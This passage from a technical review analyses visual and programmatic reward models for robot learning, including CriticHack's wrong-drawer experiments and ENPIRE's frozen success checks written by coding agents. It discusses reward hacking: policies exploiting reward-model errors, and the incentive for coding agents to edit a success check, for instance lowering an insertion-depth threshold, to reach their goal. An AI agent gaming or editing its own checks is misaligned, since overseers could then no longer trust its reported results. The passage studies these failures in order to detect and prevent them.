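The loss gives such images a compromise score. Suppose ten identical images show a cube between the fingers. In nine the gripper is holding the cube, and in one it has just lost its grip. The network compares each with a reference image whose exact reward lies between the two cases. The loss is lowest when the network gives the ambiguous image a 90% chance of being better, which requires

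Δs = τ log 9

or about 1.1 with τ = 0.5. All ten images then score 1.1 above the reference, including the one in which the cube is falling. More images of the same kind would not help.

The policy gets the penalty only once the failure is visible. If the cube slips but still looks held for ten steps, the score doesn't drop until the cube is visibly on the table. The penalty is also late for a spill that shows only in the final image.

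Earlier images can help by showing, for example, that a cube has stopped rising with the gripper and has probably slipped. In Fang and colleagues' tests, adding one past frame reduced the average error from 0.096 to 0.088, and a second reduced it to 0.081, but a third raised it to 0.086. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, note that longer histories provide stronger evidence but are less practical while the robot is running.

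*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents REMORA, a model with a fixed-size memory that it updates at each frame. REMORA keeps several possible progress values and outputs the likely one closest to its previous estimate. Averaging them would fail when an image fits both 20% and 80% progress, because 50% is wrong in either case. On real parcel-handling and bottle-scanning tasks that included drops and recoveries, REMORA tracked progress more accurately than SARM, an earlier model. Using the closest likely value could still delay the detection of a slip, because "held" remains the closest value until the images make it unlikely.

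Some differences may never be clear in a colour image. *RARM* (2026) lists small contact changes, grasp stability and force among them, and suggests adding depth or touch sensing. To detect that the gripper has lost the cube, it might be enough to check whether it can close fully, an improvised test mentioned in ManiSkill's code.

### What the network copies from the simulator

A network that perfectly reproduces the simulator's ranking also reproduces any mistakes in that ranking. Meta-World's older rewards all came from one pick-and-place formula, which the designers adapted by removing steps. McLean and colleagues report that for some tasks, no amount of training on these rewards would produce a policy with a high success rate. With the newer rewards, a standard algorithm reaches about 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks after training for 20 million steps.

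The older formula also depends on whether the gripper closed earlier, so the same scene can have two different rewards. A network that receives only the current images can't learn that distinction. The newer rewards depend only on the current state. Meta-World+ offers both sets, so anyone using it to label images has to choose between them.

Rewards written by language models could introduce other errors. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports that 10.4% of Eureka's reward functions for 20 dexterous tasks let policies score highly while failing the task. If an engineer used one of these functions to label images, the network would learn to rank the failures above real progress.

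Even a correct label can depend on a convention the user doesn't expect. *EmbodimentSemantic* (2026), a dataset of spatial relations labelled from simulator state, defines "left" and "right" by the simulator's axes. An object labelled "left" can therefore appear on the right of the image when the camera is on the opposite side of the table.

For cloth and liquids, the rule itself may be hard to write. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) divided tasks into steps and compared two ways of deciding when each step was complete, a generated rule that read the simulator's state and a VLM that looked at images. Over 75 simulated tasks, policies trained with the rule succeeded 58.8% of the time, compared with 49.0% for those trained with the VLM. The VLM-trained policies did better on fluid tasks (51.9% to 39.5%) and on deformable objects (31.5% to 27.0%).

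The benchmarks' own rewards did better than either, with 73.0% on fluids and 50.0% on deformable objects. So the simulator's state was probably good enough, and the generated rules used it poorly. The comparison is also small, since only six of the 75 tasks came from SoftGym. Still, a network trained to copy one of those weak rules would do no better than the rule on average, and an engineer might get better results by asking a VLM directly.

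A simulator also can't label what it doesn't model. Suppose the training scenes contain rigid cups without water, and the reward measures only the distance to the shelf. On a real table, one cup arrives full and another half empty, with a puddle behind it. DINOv3's features may well differ between the two images, but no training pair taught the network to score the image with the puddle lower.

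## CriticHack: what happens when a policy is trained against a visual reward

A visual reward model can be right about most attempts and still train a policy badly, because training favours whatever scores well, including attempts the model mistakenly scores too highly. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CRITICHACK* by training policies on camera-based reward models while a simulator recorded what the robot actually did. The reward models received only images and the instruction, so the simulator's record was independent of the scores.

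### Opening the middle drawer

In the main task, the instruction is "open the middle drawer", and the upper drawer is already partly open. The simulator's joint positions put every attempt into one of three groups:

| Outcome | Definition |
|---|---|
| Success | The middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open |
| Wrong-object failure | The task fails, and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further |
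| Other failure | Any other failed attempt |

The robot uses a diffusion policy, which produces each short sequence of movements by refining random noise in several steps. After learning from demonstrations, this policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it for another 5,040 attempts, with one score at the end of each. Robometer's score was its estimated probability of success, based on eight frames from the attempt.

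As a control, they trained the same policy on a completion signal from the simulator. If the middle drawer ends d millimetres open, the reward is

completion = min(d/54, 1)

This is about as simple as a grounded feature can be: one stored joint position divided by a constant.

The table gives the changes in percentage points. The last column counts every attempt that opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, including those that count as successes because they also opened the middle drawer.

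| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures | Upper drawer opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The 95% intervals extend 3 to 5 points on either side, so the +1.6 for the completion signal may be no change. Success and wrong-object failures both rose in all five Robometer runs. By the end, the policy succeeded in about 27% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 25%.

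The published recipe penalizes the policy for every step it takes and ends the attempt once Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. In a set of 4,464 stored attempts, the probability passed that threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It also did so about 60 steps earlier for the wrong drawer, so pulling the wrong drawer incurred a smaller total step penalty.

With a different starting policy and drawer layout, the effect was smaller. Robometer training raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points, while the control raised success by 13.3 points and did not increase wrong-object failures.

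Luo and colleagues also ran policies from the main experiment, without further training, on a Franka arm facing a full-size copy of the cabinet, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on the completion signal. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the completion signal. The Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 29 trials and the right one in 21. The 14.2-point difference between the two rewards' wrong-object rates has a wide interval, from about 4 to 25 points, but is in the same direction as in simulation.

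### Why the usual checks pass

Before training, an engineer would probably check whether the reward model scores successes above failures. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the initial policy's attempts, but 0.539 when the only failures included were wrong-object failures.

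The overall figure is an average weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Of the 424 failures, 72 (17%) were wrong-object failures, and 352 (83%) were other failures, which Robometer separated from successes with an AUROC of 0.914:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76.

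Luo and colleagues also rescored stored attempts with different instructions. Changing the instruction to "pick up the cup" lowered the average score of successful drawer attempts from 0.68 to 0.01, so Robometer does use the instruction. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer scored 0.75, while those that had opened the top drawer scored 0.60. Robometer's score depends on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong drawer higher, but by a smaller margin.

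Other reward models make similar mistakes with ordinary objects. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), the robot has to put an onion in a pot but puts an egg there instead. The correct score is 1 out of 5, but the comparison models gave the attempt a 4 or 5.

The other usual check is whether success rises during training. It passes too, because success does rise.

### Why both outcomes grow

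Many training methods limit how far a policy can move from its starting point. Let π₀(o) be the initial share of attempts with outcome o, π(o) the new share and r(o) the outcome's score. The method maximizes

Σ π(o) r(o) − β Σ π(o) log(π(o)/π₀(o))

The first sum is the average score. The second, the KL divergence, measures how much the shares have changed, and β sets the penalty for changing them. At the maximum, no small shift between outcomes improves the total, which requires r(o) − β log(π(o)/π₀(o)) to be the same for every outcome. Solving for π gives

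π*(o) ∝ π₀(o) · exp(r(o)/β)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), a paper on language models, presents the same formula as a Bayesian update, with π₀ as the prior and the exponential as the evidence.

Here is the calculation with the drawer policy's initial shares, illustrative scores and β = 0.4:

| Outcome | Initial share | Score | exp(score/0.4) | Share × exponential | New share |
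|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.6 | 4.48 | 0.76 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14% | 0.6 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.2 | 1.65 | 1.14 | 45% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common as the other failures become rarer, and the ratio between them stays at 17 to 14. Robometer's real average scores were close to these, at 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and a little under 0.2 for the rest.

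The same shift appears in individual attempts. With the other starting policy, Luo and colleagues compared the same 512 test situations before and after each of five Robometer runs. Across the five runs, 302 failures that did not involve the wrong object became successes, and another 189 became wrong-object failures. Movement between these two growing groups nearly cancelled out, with 45 successes becoming wrong-object failures and 50 wrong-object failures becoming successes.

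When β is large, the policy changes only slightly, and an outcome becomes more likely exactly when its average score is above the overall average. In the example, the overall average is 0.32, well below 0.6. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a similar condition for language models, in which a behaviour becomes more common if it is overrepresented among high-scoring answers.

Stronger training can eventually lower the success rate. Suppose the wrong-object failures in the example score 0.7 instead of 0.6. At β = 0.4, the formula gives 28% successes and 30% wrong-object failures. At β = 0.05, it gives 14% successes, fewer than before training, and 86% wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues saw this in a restricted version of the experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 and successes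 fell from 12 to 4.

That is the more familiar form of reward hacking, and checking the success rate reveals it. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that policies rewarded by general-purpose VLMs such as GPT-5 and Gemini learned to raise the estimated progress without solving the task. The VLMs repeatedly gave partial credit when objects were merely close together or well aligned.

The formula can only redistribute behaviour that the initial policy shows, while real training can also produce new behaviour. Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial drawer attempts to match the score increase from Robometer training. This gave a 7.2-point rise in wrong-object failures, compared with a measured rise of 10.2 points over eight runs.

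### Predicting the result for two red cubes

A stacking task was a harder test of the argument. The robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, and a decoy of nearly the same red lies nearby. The initial policy mostly picks a cube by its position, so when it stacks the decoy, it usually does so instead of stacking the target. The relevant comparison is therefore between the scores for stacking the decoy and stacking the target.

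Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube was there. Luo and colleagues predicted that decoy stacks would increase only if the decoy was in that position.

| Placement | Prediction | Decoy stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, target second | No increase | 18% → 0% |
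| Target first, training with near-red and blue decoys | No increase | 18% → 0% |

With a blue decoy, the score depends more on which cube the robot stacks, and the policy chooses the same position for both decoy colours. Training with both decoys therefore favoured the target's position.

The drawer rule would have been wrong for the middle row. Decoy stacks from the first position scored about 0.52, above the overall average of 0.34, yet they disappeared. Anyone using this argument has to know which attempts are likely to replace which, and that depends on the policy.

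### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turn the argument into a test that needs only the initial policy:

1. Run the policy and label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
2. Score every attempt with the reward model.
3. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

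This takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them the prediction was made before training. On a physical robot, a person can label the videos. In the Franka trials run before training, Robometer's average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 across all attempts, so the warning would have been clear.

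The nine studies cover only two tasks, though, and someone has to think of the failure in advance. The wrong drawer is easy to anticipate. For a less obvious mistake, watching the highest-scoring failures to see what they have in common would probably help.

### Putting the other drawers back

A wrong-object failure scores well because the images show an opened drawer, so the repair removes that evidence. After each simulated attempt, the program restores the state at each of the eight frames, returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting pose, and renders the images again. The same Robometer then scores the new images. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its starting position.

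The average score for wrong-object failures then fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the new scores raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the wrong-object failure rate by 1.9 points, about the same as training on the completion signal. In the stacking placement where Robometer had raised decoy stacks to 69%, decoy stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the Franka, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. Re-rendering the images without moving anything back did not help.

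A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. Training on it cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512, because the initial policy had nudged another drawer at least that far in 85 of its 88 successes. A small classifier worked, but it was trained on 384 attempts with success labels from the simulator, and on a real robot somebody would have to supply those labels.

Luo and colleagues did all the re-rendering in simulation and ran only the finished policies on the real robot. Scoring a real attempt this way would require the pose of every movable object in each scored frame, a 3D model of each object, and realistic images of the rearranged scene. Scans and pose estimates like IKER's could supply much of this, but there would be errors whenever the arm hides something.

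The program would also need to identify the middle drawer so that it leaves that one alone. But if it can do that and measure how far each drawer is open, it can compute the completion feature directly. On hardware, re-rendering makes more sense for tasks like folding a cloth with a few boxes on the table, where the goal is hard to write as a formula and the other objects are easy to track.

Some tasks also require the robot to move an object that the instruction doesn't name, like the shoe box in IKER's shoe-rack task. Putting the box back in the images would leave it in the way of the shoes, so a good attempt might score badly.

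Another option is to retrain the reward model. Liang and colleagues already trained Robometer on mismatched videos and instructions, but in many of those pairs the video probably shows an entirely different activity from the instruction. That would explain why Robometer rejects "pick up the cup" but confuses two drawers. Luo and colleagues recommend training on the same action applied to a different object in the same scene. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) fine-tunes Robometer on counterfactual failures, but how much this helps here would depend largely on whether those failures include examples like these.

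### RARM withholds reward from uncertain matches

*RARM*, published in June 2026, four months before CriticHack, tries to prevent false rewards by requiring a confident match. It needs one video of a successful attempt, which it divides into overlapping five-frame clips. Each clip gets a progress value from 0 to 1 according to its place in the video. During training, a small network compares the robot's latest clip c with every reference clip and finds the best match, clip j. The match counts only if its similarity score satisfies

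g(c, j) ≥ m_j − 0.5

where m_j is the highest score that clip j gets when the network compares the reference video with itself. The robot earns a reward of 1 if the match passes and its progress value is higher than any so far. Otherwise it earns nothing, so it can't collect rewards by staying in a promising position.

In one comparison, RARM gave a failed attempt at folding a shirt half as much reward as a successful one. Under the same rule of rewarding only new highs, Robometer gave the failure 88% as much as the success. Without the confidence test, RARM gave the failure almost twice as much as the success.

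RARM also did well on real robots. After 90 practice attempts, the trained policies had these results in 30 trials:

| Task | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Take an eraser out of a box | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass a container between two arms | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold a shirt | 7 | 9 | 25 |

None of these experiments tested whether the robot would act on the wrong object. RARM takes no text instruction, so only the reference video shows which drawer to open. In a simulated pulling task, RARM still worked when the object in the reference video had a different colour, shape and texture from the robot's. This is useful when the only available video shows a different object, but it suggests that a robot that wrongly pulls the upper drawer might still match the reference quite well. The drawer's position in the image might be enough to lower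 the score, and the check from CriticHack would be an easy way to find out.

A model's confidence in its own answer comes from the same parameters as the answer and inherits the same biases, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*. They instead estimate reliability from outside the model, by looking up how often the model was right on similar labelled examples. When the estimate is low, their robot asks the person a question or moves an obstacle before it acts. RARM's threshold comes from its own similarity scores, so it can filter out vague matches but may well accept a confident wrong one.

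### A feature for the named drawer

The completion signal avoided the problem because it measures how far the middle drawer is open. An attempt that pulls only the upper drawer gets zero, however convincing the images look. A program on a physical robot could do the same by finding the middle drawer with a detector and measuring the position of its front with a depth camera.

But this only works if the detector chooses the right drawer. According to its model card, *SAM 3* doesn't support referring expressions, which pick out one object by description. A program might therefore have to detect every "drawer", sort the results by height and take the middle one. Detectors that do accept such descriptions also make mistakes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Heuristic-inspired Reasoning Priors Facilitate Data-Efficient Referring Object Detection*, note that detectors trained with few labels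 often fail to use cues such as "on the left". Molmo, the pointing model that some CaP-X programs used, found the described object in 67% of cases on the RoboRefIt benchmark.

If the detector always picks the upper drawer, the feature is worse than Robometer, because it gives full marks to wrong-object failures and nothing to successes. Occasional errors can also do harm. Suppose the detector picks the upper drawer in a random 20% of attempts, each success opens only the middle drawer fully, each wrong-object failure opens only the upper one fully, and other failures open neither. Successes then average 0.8 and wrong-object failures 0.2. With the initial shares of 17% and 14%, the overall average is

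0.17 × 0.8 + 0.14 × 0.2 ≈ 0.16

Since 0.2 is above 0.16, even gentle training would make wrong-object failures more common. The break-even error rate is about one attempt in six, but it falls to about one in 18 for a policy that starts with 5% success, so a weak policy needs a more reliable detector.

Random errors near a distance threshold mostly add noise, as in the gripper and cup example, but a policy can learn to cause an error that depends on its own movements. If the detector switches to the upper drawer whenever the arm hides the middle one, the policy may learn to hold the arm there and pull the upper drawer. A program can prevent this by choosing the drawer before the arm moves and keeping that choice throughout the attempt. If the cabinet and camera stay put, a person can check the marked image once, and the program can reuse that choice for every practice attempt.

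## ENPIRE: coding agents that write reward checks for real sensors

A feature such as "how far the middle drawer is open" avoids some of a visual reward model's mistakes, but someone has to write it for each task and test it on real sensor readings. In June 2026, researchers from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley gave most of that work to coding agents in *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026). *ENPIRE* has two stages. In the first, an agent sets up a physical task with some human feedback so that the task can run unattended. The agent writes safety limits, a routine that resets the scene after each attempt, and a check that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The researchers then freeze these programs. In the second stage, agents try to raise the success rate by changing the robot's policy or how it trains.

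The check supplies both the reward and the score that agents use to compare policies. Eureka could compare its rewards using a separate success measure from the simulator. A robot at a real table has no such measure, so an error in the check affects both the training and the results.

### From labelled clips to a frozen check

People provide a few minutes of labelled successes and failures, and set targets for precision, recall and delay. Precision is the share of attempts passing the check that really succeeded, so the policy gets rewards for failures when precision is low. Recall is the share of real successes that the check passes. If it is low, some good attempts earn no reward.

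To write a check for whether a zip tie is fastened, the agent used the SAM 3 segmenter and searched for phrases that made it mark the right parts. To remove the background, the agent also adjusted the image crop and which depths to ignore.

SAM 3's success at finding objects depends heavily on how they are worded. In a separate test on 20 objects in a simulated kitchen, it found 10 in small images and 14 in larger ones when given their original names. With phrases written by the agent, it found 14 in small images and up to 17 in larger ones. "Bottle" worked in the smallest images, where "water bottle" had failed, and "stick" worked for a cream cheese stick. No phrase worked for the sugar cube. A broader phrase can also match the wrong thing, as with the search for a spill in CaP-X.

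The agent also had to make the check fast. It converted the model to ONNX, a format for running trained networks efficiently, and compiled it to process several objects in one pass. This brought the delay under 150 milliseconds. The policy chooses 30 actions a second, so a result can still be four or five actions out of date.

Xiao and colleagues scored the zip-tie check on a held-out set of labelled images. The agent could study failures, but it could not train on this set or change how the score was computed. Many model-written checks get less testing. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, reports that a system called Code-as-Monitor tests its generated checks only to confirm that the code runs, and that ReKep doesn't compare its generated constraints with what the task requires.

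A held-out set becomes less informative if the agent keeps using it to choose between versions. Suppose it contains 40 independent examples and the agent tries 100 versions of the check, each with a true accuracy of 90%. The chance that a particular version gets all 40 right is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, but the chance that at least one does is 77% if their errors are independent. Similar versions make similar errors, so the actual chance would be lower. A second labelled set, used only once at the end, would avoid the problem.

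### A zip tie from two sides

To fasten a zip tie, the robot has to push the strap through a small opening in the head. NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* project page shows how the check works:

1. A detector draws boxes around the head and the strap in images from the top camera and the right camera.
2. A segmentation model marks the exact pixels of each part.
3. For each view, the program tests whether the strap passes through the head by more than a fixed length.
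4. It combines the two answers into a reward of 0 or 1.

The length threshold should reject a strap whose tip has only just entered the opening. A strap 1 cm above the head can appear to go through it in the top camera's image because the two overlap, but the second view, from the side, shows the gap. A failed attempt can still look successful in both views, but only if the strap lines up with the head in each.

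Xiao and colleagues added the second view to prevent false positives, which suggests both cameras must agree before the robot gets a reward. Suppose each view wrongly passes 10% of failures and misses 5% of successes. If the errors are independent, requiring both views reduces false positives to 1% but raises misses to almost 10%. The benefit is smaller when the same mistake affects both views, for example if SAM 3 marks another strap on the table.

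### A pin judged by sight, height and force

For pin insertion, the instruction is to give a reward of 1 if the pin is fully inserted and held in place. The holes are 4 mm across, and the robot's gripper can hide them during insertion. The agent proposed a check that combines the alignment of the pin's tip with the hole in the camera image, the insertion depth from the joint encoders, and the torque at the end of the arm, which indicates contact force.

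Xiao and colleagues don't give the thresholds, but the table shows how the three signals should differ in some typical situations.

| Situation | Tip aligned with the hole | Gripper low enough | Contact force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin hovering over the hole | Yes | No | No |
| Pin caught on the rim | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pin pushed into a neighbouring hole | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pin dropped, empty gripper lowered | Unclear, because the fingers may hide the hole | Yes | No |
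| Pin fully inserted | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A camera alone could confuse the first two rows with the last, because a pin above a hole looks much like a pin in it from overhead. The gripper's height distinguishes these cases to within the arm's accuracy. But the encoders measure the gripper's position, not the pin's, so a gripper that has dropped the pin can still reach the right height. The force signal helps rule that out. The agents also used gripper torque in their reset routines, where Xiao and colleagues found it crucial for detecting slips.

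The torque signal would be hard to replace with a better camera, because whether something is "held in place" depends partly on forces. In simulation, *Gym-Anything for Robotics* similarly measures, where possible, the mechanism or sensor signal that defines completion. For example, a barcode label counts as applied only if software can read the barcode in a rendered camera image.

### What the 99% counts

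With these frozen checks, the agents developed policies that reached 99% success on tasks including pin insertion, cutting a zip tie and Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The figure is the chance of success within one rollout that allows eight tries. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded only 44% of the time on each try would reach it:

1 − (1 − 0.44)⁸ ≈ 0.99

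The tries are not independent, because the robot can respond to what went wrong on the previous try. Xiao and colleagues argue that this ability to recover matters for real use. That seems reasonable, but the 99% is measured over several tries, so it can't be compared with success rates from single attempts.

The reset routine also shortens the task. For insertion, it picks up the pin and holds it over the hole, so the policy starts at the hardest part, where the robot needs practice. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of coding agents for physical tasks, warns that resetting only to convenient states leaves out the states in which a program most needs testing. Here, the result doesn't show how well the policy would cope with a pin that it had picked up badly itself.

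The agents had to reach 50 consecutive successes on pin insertion. One agent with one robot took more than an hour and a half to get close to a perfect success rate, while eight agents with eight robots took about 40 minutes. The eight agents shared code through Git and copied each other's successful changes. The policy reached a 100% success rate sooner than an earlier method that relied on human help.

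Fifty successes in a row is strong evidence of a reliable policy, but a policy with a true success rate of 95% would do this about 8% of the time, and a team that tests many policies is more likely to see such a streak by chance. In NVIDIA's timeline of the search, the best training idea added 10.8 percentage points, while a step labelled "Re-evaluate" added 12.5. The page doesn't explain that label. If it means the agents ran the same policies again, chance or changing conditions moved the score more than any single idea did.

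### Push-T in simulation and on the table

For Push-T, the agents wrote control programs and improved them by trial and error, without training a neural network. In simulation, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 reached 95% success in about two hours, and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6 took about twice as long. On the physical robot, two of the three failed. These models are older than those in Embodied First Exam, so newer agents might do better.

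Xiao and colleagues attribute the failures to friction, robot dynamics and object movements that vary between trials. Perception also differs on the table, where the arm can block the top camera's view of the T, so the researchers gave the agents one command to move the arm out of view and another to return it to continue pushing. The experiment doesn't show how many of the failures came from measuring the T's position and how many from pushing it.

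Results on an easier version of the real task suggest that an agent doesn't always need to view images directly. Codex first succeeded after 55 minutes when it could view images, 72 minutes when it had only text and whatever it could extract from the images with code, and 99 minutes when it had to ask a separate vision model about each image. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the agent could infer enough about the task from other logged signals, and that the repeated questions slowed it down. Well-chosen logged features could therefore help the agent as well as the reward.

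### The checks' own error rates

People set targets for precision and recall, but neither the paper nor the project page reports the values the finished checks achieved. Xiao and colleagues also don't describe a separate human count of successes in the final attempts, so it is unclear how many of the recorded successes were real.

The eight tries make this more important, because each failed try gives the check another chance to pass a failure by mistake. The table shows what a recorded success rate of 99% could mean if the rollout ends as soon as the check passes a try. It assumes that the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, and that the check never misses a success.

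| Failed tries that the check wrongly passes | Real success rate per try | Rollouts that really succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 99% |
| 1% | 43% | 98% |
| 5% | 41% | 92% |
| 14% | 35% | 78% |

The last row is plausible for a check tested on a few minutes of video. If the clips show 20 separate failures, a check that wrongly passes 14% of failures would still reject all 20 about 5% of the time. Hundreds of frames from the same 20 attempts would add little evidence, since neighbouring frames show nearly the same thing.

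Precision also changes as the policy improves. If a check passes 95% of successes and 5% of failures, its precision is 95% on an even mix of the two, but only 68% for an early policy that succeeds in 10% of attempts. The coffee sensor gave many false alarms where coffee was rare for the same reason. A check that meets a precision target on balanced clips can therefore fall well short of it at the start of training.

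For a rough comparison, the best of 13 VLM-based failure detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 on the FailBench benchmark, according to Li, Luo and colleagues' survey. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 0.5. A check written for one zip tie and two fixed views should do better than a general detector, but we can't tell by how much without its error rates.

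*RoMA* (2026) gives more detail about its checks, which agents write for simulated tasks. Each check must return false for the starting state, true for a constructed goal state, and false for every counterexample, such as a partly completed task. These tests exposed a fault in 12.9% of the reports, and the agents revised 20.1% of the environments after such a report. Most accepted environments had at least one counterexample, but the median was only two. These checks read exact positions and contacts from the simulator, so a check that relies on cameras could well need more testing.

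An ENPIRE user could estimate the check's false positives with fairly little effort, because the system saves video from every attempt. If a person watches 100 randomly chosen passes and finds no failures, the true share of failures among all passes is probably below 3%. Estimating recall would also require watching some of the attempts the check rejected.

### A frozen check and a changing policy

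Freezing the check prevents the agents from editing it to raise their score. They have a strong incentive to do so because their instructions ask for 100% success over every window of 50 episodes. They can also run commands without human approval. If they could edit the check, the quickest way to reach the goal might be to lower the required insertion depth by a few millimetres. Freezing also keeps the comparison fair when eight agents test different ideas, because every policy has to meet the same standard.

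In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard. They want a self-improving system to be judged by an independent evaluator that it can't read, train on or modify. ENPIRE can't modify its frozen check, but its policies train on the results, so the check can't also be independent evidence that they have improved.

The policy can still exploit an error that was in the check when the researchers froze it. For example, the gripper limits its grip force to avoid damage, so a pin caught on the rim might slide up between the fingers as the arm pushes down. All three parts of the check could then pass with the pin still outside the hole, because the tip would be aligned with the hole, the gripper would be low, and the motors would register resistance. If none of the labelled failures included this case, the held-out score would not reflect the error. Training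 could then make this failure more common by rewarding it, as happened with the wrong drawer in CriticHack.

This is why Wan and colleagues warn that accuracy on a fixed set of attempts can overstate how well a check will work as a reward. In ENPIRE, the agents' search adds to the pressure that training puts on the check, because the agents keep the highest-scoring ideas, including any whose scores come partly from the check's mistakes.

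A narrow check can hold up under training, though. In CriticHack's drawer task, Luo and colleagues trained policies on a frozen, task-specific success classifier. Success rose by 15.8 points over six runs, and wrong-object failures did not increase. But the researchers already knew to look for wrong-object failures, so the result doesn't show whether a narrow check would hold up against a failure nobody had thought of, such as the sliding pin.

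A frozen check can also become outdated. Its crops and depth limits suit particular camera positions, and its phrases for SAM 3 suit particular objects. The error rate may change if someone bumps a camera, buys zip ties in another colour, or runs a check written at one station on seven others. Repeating a few labelled successes and failures at each station would reveal the larger changes. If the check needs repair, the engineer can run the new version on the saved video and sensor readings from earlier attempts, so that old and new policies remain comparable.

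Wan and colleagues suggest detecting exploitation by scoring attempts a second time with a panel of checks that the policy never trained on. At regular points during training, the engineer would run the panel on attempts that passed the training check and record how many fail. For the pin, one check could use a depth camera to measure the height of the pin's top after the gripper has let go and moved away. A pin that had only slid up between the fingers would stick out too far or fall over. For the zip tie, the robot could pull on the strap to test whether it holds.
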